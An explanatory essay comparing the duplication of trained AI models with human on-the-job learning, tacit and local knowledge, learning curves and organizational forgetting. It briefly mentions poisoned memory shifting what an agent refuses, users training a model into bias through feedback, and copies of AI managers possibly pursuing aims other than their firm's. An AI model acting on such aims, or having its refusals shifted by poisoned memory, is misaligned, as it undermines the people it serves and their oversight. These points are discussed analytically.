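# Copying AI expertise compared with learning on the job and tacit knowledge

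## What is being compared: trained models, working organizations and two kinds of knowledge

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies of the model as their computers allow. Each copy starts with every skill the original had. People, by contrast, take years to learn a trade and teach it to others through schooling, supervision and practice, and some of it is lost each time. But they keep learning for as long as they work, and the organizations that employ them build up knowledge that no newcomer arrives with.

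A firm that needs a thousand new engineers has to find them, interview them and persuade them to leave other jobs. When they start, none of them knows how the firm's own systems fit together, and they will interrupt existing staff with questions for a good while. If an AI model can do the same engineering work, a firm with enough computers can run a thousand equally skilled copies of it, with no recruiting and no apprenticeship.

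After a year, the comparison is less one-sided. The thousand engineers have each learned different things on the job. One knows why the billing system fails at the end of every quarter, and another knows which customer to call before changing anything. The thousand copies still have the skills they started with, unless the developer has replaced the model. Whatever they learned on the job survives only in written notes, if somebody set up the system to keep them.

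### Where a model's skills sit, and why they stay as they are

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units loosely inspired by nerve cells. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight, and training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages, starting with pre-training. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, for example by rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers do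 not write the model's skills in by hand, and training produces a set of weights rather than a list of those skills.

Deployment is the period after training, when the model does work for users. A deployed model computes with its weights but does not change them. New information comes in through the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any files the model has opened. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as a working memory, separate from the text the model trained on. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A model with three of a firm's old bug reports in its context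 window may well write a new one in the same style. This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the window.

An engineer's brain keeps changing on the job, but developers mostly keep a model's weights fixed after deployment, for several reasons. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) list three drawbacks of updating a deployed model: the computing infrastructure needed for training, the risk of catastrophic forgetting (new training overwrites the weights that held older abilities), and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks after every change. The three researchers work for a company that builds memory systems for models with fixed weights, so they have some interest in these drawbacks looking serious.

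But the cost of new checks also troubles researchers who want weights to change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for released models to keep updating themselves, treats the loss of certification as the main obstacle, ahead of the price of computing time. Between a model's release and retirement, its weights are benchmarked, reviewed by testers who try to make the model misbehave, put through customers' own integration tests and, increasingly, signed off by an outside party. These results apply only to that exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use once the weights change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi made a similar point at Davos, saying that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning after deployment. The article adds that malicious users could easily teach a model to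 be racist if every user's feedback altered its weights.

"Fixed" needs a qualification, because developers do change products that are already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts updates after deployment, often through further training, as a normal stage of development. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of providers' disclosure practices, examines changes made without an announcement, a new version number or a new evaluation. The study found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one that went through the published tests. So a product may well run on different weights in June than in March. But a copy's work does not normally change the weights by itself. The developer has to collect a record of that work, train on it and release the result.

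### Weights plus stored state

A compact notation for all this comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps with software tools) get better with experience. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $s$ for the stored state, meaning everything the system keeps outside the weights from one task to the next: memory files, records of past cases, written procedures. A deployed system is then the pair $(\theta, s)$. When a new task begins, the software around the model puts the relevant parts of $s$ into the context window. Let $e$ stand for experience, which covers what happened during the work and any feedback on it. Learning is an update of the pair,

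$$(\theta, s) \;\to\; (\theta', s') = U(\theta, s, e),$$

where $U$ is whatever procedure turns experience into a lasting change. Training a network in the ordinary way changes $\theta$. For an agent whose weights stay fixed, the update shrinks to $U(\theta, s, e) = (\theta, s')$.

Suppose one of the thousand copies discovers that a firm's tests always fail unless somebody restarts a certain server first. Here $e$ is the record of the failed run, the restart and the run that worked. The copy can add a line about the restart to a notes file, which changes $s$. Any copy that later reads the file will know to restart the server, but copies that never open it will keep failing. Alternatively, the developer can gather many such records and train on them, which changes $\theta$. Every copy started from the new weights then has whatever the training managed to teach, without needing to read a file.

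Most current agents learn on the job only through stored state, not through changes to their weights. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and surrounding software, and in all of them the weights stayed frozen while the stored state carried over from task to task.

The pair is a simplification. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where experience can persist: the context window, the model's activations, an external store and the weights. The context window lasts only as long as the session. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads. A system can save and reload them, but they are tied to the model that produced them, and people can hardly inspect or edit them. Saved activations belong to $s$. Much of the later argument concerns the trade-off between the external store and the weights. People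 can read, correct or delete an entry in the store, but the entry has no effect unless the system retrieves it at the right moment. A change to the weights works without retrieval and may carry over to cases unlike the one that prompted it, but it takes more resources to make and is hard to find or undo afterwards.

Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. *Context Scaling* (2026) points out that a poisoned memory or a bad summary can spread errors from session to session, and that repeated changes to the stored state $s$ can shift what a system refuses to do, even though $\theta$ stays the same. This partly weakens the certification argument for freezing weights. Testers examined $\theta$ together with the system's $s$ at the time, and $s$ will be different after a year of note-taking.

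In this notation the firm's thousand copies are $(\theta, s_1), (\theta, s_2)$ and so on up to $(\theta, s_{1000})$. They all share the same $\theta$, but each may have different notes. Starting another copy reproduces $\theta$, but it reproduces a set of notes only if someone supplies them too. An engineer's knowledge can't be separated this way, because what she learned from her degree and from her last three years in the billing department is in the same brain, and nobody can duplicate either.

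### Tacit knowledge and local knowledge

Two distinct ideas, which people often confuse, help describe what the engineers gain in their first year.

The first is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The term goes back to the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, and its best-known statement is in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already worked out what this means for skills. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it, and she may even ride well while holding a wrong theory of it. On Polanyi's account, she relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and the skill would break down if she turned her full attention to the movements. He found the same structure in intellectual work. Medical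 students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until they have learned to apply them at the bedside, and a doctor's ability to recognize a disease keeps improving with practice.

Scholars of management disagree about whether the "have not" or the "cannot" in the definition matters more. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the term popular in business with a 1995 book in which firms convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, objects that this misreads Polanyi, who never saw tacit knowledge as just knowledge that no one had yet written down. For example, the rule for staying upright on a bicycle can be written down, but it hardly helps anyone to ride. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider should steer a curve whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so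 at twice the speed the curve need be only a quarter as sharp. Still, Polanyi did not think that every part of a skill was beyond description. He granted that studies of movement can identify some of its elements and that this may be useful in training, but the pupil must find out alone how to put them together.

Economists use the idea to explain why expertise spreads slowly. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), no set of instructions is complete, and people learn the rest by doing the work alongside more experienced colleagues. The thousand new engineers need those colleagues even if the firm's manuals are excellent.

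Local knowledge is knowledge that is useful only in one workplace, team, customer base or time. The classic account is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek called it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. He allowed that a committee of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends heavily on knowing which machine is idle, whose skill is going to waste and what surplus stock can be drawn on when supplies stop. He reminded readers how much anyone has to learn in a job after finishing the formal training for it. He also thought that such knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

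Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit but not local. Someone who learned in Delhi can ride an unfamiliar bicycle in Oslo. Hayek gives an example of knowledge that is local but easy to put into words. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. A sentence such as "The ship sails on Thursday with half her hold free" states this knowledge completely, though most of it is worthless once the ship has left.

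Plenty of knowledge is both tacit and local, such as a mechanic's ear for one old machine. But the two properties raise different problems for anyone who wants to replace hiring with copying. Tacit knowledge may not have entered $\theta$ during training, because nobody could write it down. If it did, every copy has it. Local knowledge may be easy to write down, but no training run could have included Thursday's half-empty ship, because training took place before then. Such knowledge has to enter through the context window or the stored state, in each place and again each week.

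### The dispute behind the comparison

In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers begin to use less of it, though hardly any of them know what happened. The market has used more knowledge than any person in it has. Corporations, states and scientific communities also achieve things that no single member could, and some people argue that this makes them a precedent for advanced AI. Others reply that AI is different because it can be copied, whereas no corporation has ever been able to duplicate its best engineer a thousand times. The dispute is about how knowledge spreads, and specifically about when copying a trained model beats the slower ways in which institutions pass on what they know, given that the institutions' members keep learning while the copies' weights mostly stay fixed.

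## What copying a trained model duplicates, what it costs and what it leaves out

### One file, many workers

The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, take up about 1.4 terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 19 minutes. Once the operator loads them into the memory of a group of chips, the model is ready to use. Nobody needs to find out which weights hold its skill at debugging, or put that skill into words, because the transfer copies all the weights.

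Running a model takes more memory than its weights occupy. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a set of tests from the research centre imec, reports that a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips had 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K3's weights but not for the activations that pile up as the model reads. A machine with eight B300 chips had 2.3 terabytes and served sixteen sessions at once, all sharing one set of weights because there was no room for a second. Adding another AI worker therefore often means just opening another session, with its own context window and perhaps its own notes. Sessions can share weights only if they all use the same ones, so separately updated copies are more expensive to serve.

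Copies of a model have the same skills but don't always produce the same work. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so two copies that get the same bug report may propose different fixes, although both draw on the same range of likely fixes.

### The cost of one more copy

Let $T$ be the one-time cost of training, $c$ the cost of running one copy for a year and $n$ the number of copies, and suppose the developer replaces the model after a year. The total bill is $T + nc$, so

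$$\text{cost per copy} = \frac{T}{n} + c.$$

As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the cost per copy approaches $c$. Human training has no term that shrinks this way. If it costs $t$ to train an engineer and $w$ to employ her for a year, the thousandth engineer costs $t + w$, the same as the first.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. That was part of about $5 billion spent on computing for research and development, most of which went to experiments, synthetic data and other work that never became a product. As a rough value for $T$, the lower figure suits someone who already knows what works and needs only the final run, while the higher one suits a developer at the frontier, who also has to pay for the search.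 The lower figure is still a reasonable order of magnitude for one large run, since Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a programming task that takes a person an hour would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. At $5 per hour of human work and 2,000 hours a year, $c$ is $10,000.

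| Copies in use for a year | Cost per copy, $T$ = $500 million | Cost per copy, $T$ = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $510,000 | $5,010,000 |
| 10,000 | $60,000 | $510,000 |
| 100,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,500 | $15,000 |

An engineer paid $50 an hour costs $100,000 a year. If training cost $500 million, the model becomes cheaper than her at about 5,600 copies, or about 56,000 if training cost $5 billion. So a firm that wants a thousand engineers can't sensibly train its own frontier model. It has to rent copies from a developer that spreads the training cost $T$ over many customers.

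These numbers are crude. The $5 comes from the price that OpenAI charged, which may already include a contribution to training, so the table probably counts some of $T$ twice. The $5 also applies only to tasks that the model can finish. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 per year. At that rate, $5 of work would cost less than 40 cents a year later, provided the firm did not move to a stronger and more expensive model. Developers' budgets, however, have grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the arguments about copying depend mostly on the form of the equation, which none of this changes.

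### Bostrom, Hanson and Hinton

Bostrom made this argument well before there were models worth copying in this way. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists "duplicability" among the advantages of digital minds. Software can quickly fill all the available hardware with accurate copies of itself, whereas people reproduce slowly and a baby remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Bostrom lists memory sharing as a separate advantage, in which a billion copies might synchronise their databases so that each has what any of them learned in the past hour. For memory sharing only, he adds that the minds would need a standard format for what they store, which the first digital emulations of human brains would not have.

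The economist Robin Hanson wrote about those emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines scanning a human brain and running a model of its connections on a computer. An employer could then train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Because ems are copies of people, they go on learning after the copying, become less alike as their experiences differ and eventually become less flexible. A language model with fixed weights is just as easy to copy, but it doesn't learn on the job as an em or a human employee does.

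*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a talk by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, explains why brains can't be copied, even in principle, the way a trained model can. A digital computer keeps software separate from hardware. This requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but the same model can run on any suitable machine, and Hinton calls it "immortal" because it survives the loss of any one of them. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, but what it learned would work only on those circuits and would be lost with them. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal", and brains are mortal in this sense. A younger mortal computer can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. He also makes a separate claim, that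 identical digital models can combine what they learn from different data.

A company without a rival's model weights can still imitate the model by training on its outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Imitation requires training and captures only what appears in the outputs, whereas anyone with the weights can make an exact copy without training.

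### A firm made of copies

The fullest account of what copying might do to organizations is *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel assumes future AI that can do basically anything a human can, and considers what a company would look like if all its workers and managers were AIs. He thinks people who expect such systems focus too much on how clever each one will be and overlook the collective advantages of being digital.

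He imagines Google with a million AI equivalents of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." He then extends the idea to teams. Some small groups, such as the early staff of SpaceX, have been unusually productive, partly because of how their members' skills fitted together. A firm of AIs could copy the entire group and set the copies to work on a thousand projects.

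Patel expects copying to change management even more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and conduct every negotiation according to one plan. Patel argues that this would remove the principal-agent problem, which is the tendency of employees to pursue aims other than their employer's. That doesn't seem to follow, because copies with the same weights may well want the same things as one another without wanting what the firm wants. Bostrom makes the more careful claim that a "copy clan" avoids coordination problems if its members share a goal. Patel himself expects a worse principal-agent problem at the top of the firm, between AI managers who know everything about it and shareholders who know almost nothing.

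The essay's economic argument follows from $T/n$. A developer that spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to spend far more on it than anyone would spend training one person. Patel's examples are doctoral-level training in every relevant field, decades of business cases and close knowledge of every system the company uses. Extra training that costs $\Delta T$ and makes each copy's work worth $v$ more per year pays for itself within a year if $nv > \Delta T$. A $100 million course that adds $1,000 a year to the value of each copy's work does so with more than 100,000 copies, but it would not be worth buying for one employee.

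Once talent is this easy to copy, computing power becomes the scarce input, and Patel expects firms to use it where decisions matter most. He suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on running its AI chief executive, which could simulate a merger many times before proposing it. The essay also discusses merging what the copies learn, and firms copying themselves whole, which human firms have failed to do. Patel does not conclude that one company would necessarily take over the economy, because a firm's internal plans can drift from reality, and he thinks profit and loss in a market would still have to correct them.

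At the top of the essay, Patel says he is 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work, and he calls the piece "shooting-the-shit". People who cite it as a forecast tend to leave that out. The essay is better read as a list of what would follow if AI workers had no important gaps in their skills and copying preserved everything that made the original good at the job.

### Chips, and workplaces the original never saw

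Patel writes that an extra copy of a top engineer would cost pennies. That may be true of starting a copy, but each one then occupies chips for as long as it works. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many copies the world's chips could run. It calculates how many chips can be made from 2025 through 2027 given the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits production, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can serve. For today's most capable models, the result is 33 to 171 million agents at once. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they could work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

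The number of agents per chip varies enormously, which weakens any such estimate. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's figures of 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 systems and 1.4 on the older H200. The imec tests managed two sessions per chip with Kimi K3 on recent hardware, and the model took about eight times as long as the commercial service the testers compared it with, so owning a model's file does not guarantee running it well. The limit on copies is rising quickly, however. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6 times. There is still a limit at any given moment, but it is already high enough that it will not decide the choice between copying and hiring for many kinds of office work.

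Using more chips to run more copies of a model doesn't add knowledge that the original lacked. If no copy has ever worked with a firm's billing system, running a thousand copies provides no more knowledge of it than running one. Patel makes a similar point about competition between carmakers. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers or run AI workers with equal skills, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. He concludes that industry-specific data and knowledge would protect a firm once labour no longer does.

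Sharing the cost of training helps much less when the knowledge is specific to one firm. The $100 million course was a bargain because 100,000 copies could use it. A course on one firm's billing system is useful only to the copies that work there. If there are a thousand of them, a course at the same price would have to add $100,000 to the value of each one's yearly work. Patel's example of copies trained on every system the company relies on makes sense for Google, with its imagined million engineers, but not for a regional insurer. Smaller employers need a cheaper way to give their copies local knowledge, such as written notes.

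Copying a successful team raises the same difficulty. Some of what the team knows may be in stored notes about its old project, and the operator has to decide whether to copy those too. The notes would give the new team its predecessor's experience, but they might also lead it to apply the old customer's preferences to a new customer who doesn't share them.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

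When an engineer misreads a specification, a colleague who checks her work may read it correctly because the two learned their trade in different places. A second copy of the same model has the same training, so if the mistake comes from the weights, the copy is likely to make it too.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how similar such mistakes are by having ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. On a scale where 0 means the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide, the correlation averaged 0.68, with 0.59 for Llama models and 0.83 for Mistral models. The market of ten reached 67.6% accuracy, while a single agent working alone reached 70.2%. The gap is within the margin of error, but there was no sign that using ten agents improved accuracy.

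A standard formula converts such a correlation, $\rho$, into the number of independent forecasters that $N$ correlated ones are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

With $N = 10$ and $\rho = 0.68$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.4. Adding copies barely helps, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. A thousand copies would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. This limit applies when all the copies answer the same question and their answers are compared or averaged. If the thousand copies do a thousand different jobs, the firm still gets a thousand workers' output, though a flaw in the weights may spoil many of the jobs at once.

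Buying models from several developers protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% in one set of 71 models, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models it was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so the problem may grow as models improve.

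Two later papers also suggest that models from different providers can fail in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar post-training and architectures as causes. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting the providers in a system may overstate its diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

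It is harder to say how much of this is peculiar to AI. When an unlikely event happens, nearly every sensible forecaster will have been wrong in the same direction, including people who have never met. Likewise, a question with one very tempting wrong answer will produce agreement among independent test-takers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that measured excess agreement can almost vanish depending on how the analyst assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. This is a good reason not to treat 0.68 or 60% as fixed. It does less to support using copies to check one another, since a checker that gives the same wrong answer will miss the error, whatever the reason for the agreement.

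Kim and colleagues directly tested how well models check each other by using one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. They also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If twenty firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has little to gain from applying to another firm.

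## How organizations learn by doing, store what they learn and lose it

Unlike a model with fixed weights, a factory that makes the same product all year usually gets better at making it. Engineers measured this improvement in aircraft plants before the Second World War. Economists still disagree about what causes it, where the knowledge is stored and how much of it is lost when production slows or workers leave.

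### The learning curve

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the classic result in 1936: each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, their cost fell by a constant percentage. The usual formula is

$$C(x) = a\,x^{-b},$$

where $C(x)$ is the cost of the $x$-th unit, $a$ is the cost of the first and $b$ sets how quickly costs fall. Doubling $x$ always multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. On what engineers call an 80% curve, $2^{-b} = 0.8$, so $b \approx 0.32$ and every doubling cuts the unit cost by 20%.

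Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour. On an 80% curve, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) points out that the hundredth needs 80% as much labour as the fiftieth. In this example, the hundredth takes about 22,700 hours. Each further 20% cut takes longer because the plant has to double the total number of aircraft it has built. The first cut requires one more aircraft, but after the five-hundredth, the same percentage cut requires another 500.

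Wright's own version describes the average cost of all units so far, which is easy to confuse with the cost of the latest unit. In an example from *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a cost guide by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the first ten units cost $100 each on average and the slope is 90%. The first twenty then average $90, so the second ten must have averaged $80.

Neither version assumes that anyone has learned anything. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright mentioned that workers become more proficient with practice, but he also thought that longer production runs spread machine setup time over more aircraft and that better tooling let less skilled workers do the job.

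Kenneth Arrow made learning central to the theory of economic growth in a 1962 paper, "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing". In his model, people learn by solving problems that arise in production, so knowledge grows as a by-product of ordinary work. One of his examples was the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, which made no significant new investment for fifteen years while its output per hour of labour rose by about 2% a year. Arrow also thought that people soon stop learning much from repeating the same task. He measured experience by cumulative investment because people face new problems when they use each new machine.

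### A car plant and its second shift

If workers hold the knowledge behind a learning curve, a plant that replaces them should lose its gains. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, examined a similar case using detailed records of hundreds of production-line processes at a major carmaker's assembly plant. The plant had started making a new model, and its early cars had many defects. The number of defects per car fell by roughly two thirds in the first two months, then much more slowly, as expected from the formula.

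At first the plant ran one shift. When a second shift started, its workers had not been through those early weeks on the line, yet their defect rate was about as low as the first shift's had become by then. If most of the learning had consisted of the first-shift workers' own skills, the new workers should have produced many more defects for a while.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge, although much of it reached the plant through them. They find this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might report that a door keeps going on crooked, and an engineer might then adjust the fixture that holds the door. The door then goes on straight for everyone at that station, including people who join later and never hear about the problem.

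A fixture stores knowledge well because it needs no retrieval, unlike an AI agent's stored notes, and it works even if nobody remembers why it was adjusted.

Generalizing from this plant to all work would be rash. Managers design assembly lines so that each job is short and a new person can pick it up. A law firm or a research group has far fewer fixtures. The second shift may also have learned something from the first before it started, and its members presumably brought general factory skills. Still, the study separates the workers' experience from the plant's, which an ordinary learning curve cannot do, and here the plant's mattered more.

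### Routines

Much of an organization's knowledge is in its routines rather than in its equipment or any one employee. A routine is a regular way of getting something done that usually involves several people, such as how a plant orders parts or deals with a faulty batch. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the standard account in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which describes firms as collections of routines. Each person knows their own part and which message or event should trigger it, but possibly nobody knows the whole routine.

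Nelson and Winter compare an organization's routines to a person's skills. They argue that just as a person keeps up a skill by using it, an organization will "remember a routine largely by exercising it". A written procedure may help, but like the formula for steering a bicycle, it leaves out much of what people do. An employer who replaces an office's staff with copies of a model may therefore lose the routine even if the copies are better at every separate task, because the routine depended on who responded to whom. A routine that nobody has performed for a few years may also be gone, even if everyone who once performed it still works there.

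### Aircraft that became harder to build

In the formula $C(x) = a\,x^{-b}$, cost can only fall, because cumulative output $x$ never decreases. In real plants, costs sometimes rise again. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied one such case, the L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984. The first 112 followed a steep learning curve, with labour per aircraft falling by about 30% each time cumulative output doubled. Number 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours per aircraft then rose for years.

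Benkard explains this by letting experience wear away. In place of the number of aircraft built so far, he uses a stock of experience $E$ that changes each month:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1},$$

where $q$ is the number of aircraft finished in a month and $\delta$ is the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. If $\delta = 1$, nothing is lost and the ordinary learning curve returns. His estimate is $\delta = 0.96$. Over twelve months that leaves $0.96^{12}$, or 61%, of the experience the firm had at the start of the year.

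Because experience is lost over time, a firm with steady output of $q$ a month will see its stock of experience level off at $q/(1-\delta)$, which here is $25q$. A plant that builds two aircraft a month can never have more than 50 aircraft's worth of experience unless it builds faster. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year as the market for air travel rose and fell, so its stock of experience rose and fell too.

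Benkard acknowledges that "forgetting" may be a misleading word for this, because perhaps no individual forgot anything. Lockheed often could not rehire the people it laid off. Its union contract made matters worse, because senior workers had first claim on better jobs and could displace junior workers during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Some workers may have forgotten things too, since a single assembly could take up to four weeks and they did some tasks only rarely.

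Experience with one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to another. In 1978 Lockheed began making a version with a shorter fuselage in the same plants and on the same line. Benkard estimates that experience with one version counted about 70% as much when building the other. The first aircraft of the new version therefore needed about 25% more labour than another of the old version would have. This suggests that a good part of the knowledge was specific to a single version of the aircraft.

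Executives in the industry told him that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set production back by disrupting workers' routines. Firms therefore left their processes alone for as long as they could.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, questioned how much aircraft makers forget as organizations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes a comparison of costs before and after strikes at the plants that made the L-1011 and the MD-80, another airliner. During a strike the usual workers are away, but supervisors and managers keep working on the line. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal, which suggests that the people who stayed retained much of the knowledge. However, a strike is a weak test of Benkard's estimate. The Lockheed strike lasted about three months, and his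 model would predict a rise in labour of only about 8% even if the plant had built nothing in that time.

### How much the shipbuilders forgot

The best-known estimate of forgetting is far higher than Benkard's. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the US shipyards that built large numbers of Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on this research, gives their result as a loss of 15% to 25% of knowledge a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would have between 3% and 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

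This has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a less familiar ship needs more hours to build it, which can look like forgetting. His rates of loss are much lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". The essay puts them at 3% to 6% a month, which would leave roughly half to two thirds of the knowledge after a year. Claims that wartime shipyards prove organizations forget within months rely on the older figure.

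The rate of forgetting probably varies a good deal with the kind of work. Benkard observed that researchers had by then documented forgetting in only three industries (aircraft, ships and service franchises), all of which relied on labour more than machinery and had high staff turnover. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, later found it in ambulance companies too. They tried to separate the loss of experienced staff from the decay of skills in those who stayed, and found that skill decay was sizable, so keeping every employee would not have prevented all of the loss.

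A trained model does not lose skills through disuse, though new training can damage them. If a developer stores a model's weights for five years and then loads them again, the model has every skill it had before. Stored notes last just as well, but after five years many of them may be out of date.

### Nuclear weapons and the failed textbook

Estimates of forgetting treat knowledge as a single quantity, so they can't distinguish lost skills from lost documents. Learning which kind of knowledge is lost requires asking the people who had it, as the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) did with American weapons designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Nuclear weapons design is a hard test of the idea that tacit knowledge matters, because the physics is well established and designers have had the world's fastest computers.

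The study, which also appears as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with how badly the founders of the Los Alamos laboratory underestimated their task. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and most of the work went into building one.

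By the late 1980s designers had computer models with up to a million lines of code, but they still thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield. They used judgment to decide when to trust the models. They described this judgment as more of an art than a science, and passed it on by working alongside younger colleagues. A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". The interviewees counted only about 50 to 70 fully experienced designers in the country.

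Production also relied on unwritten knowledge. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the plants asked designers to judge which blemishes mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

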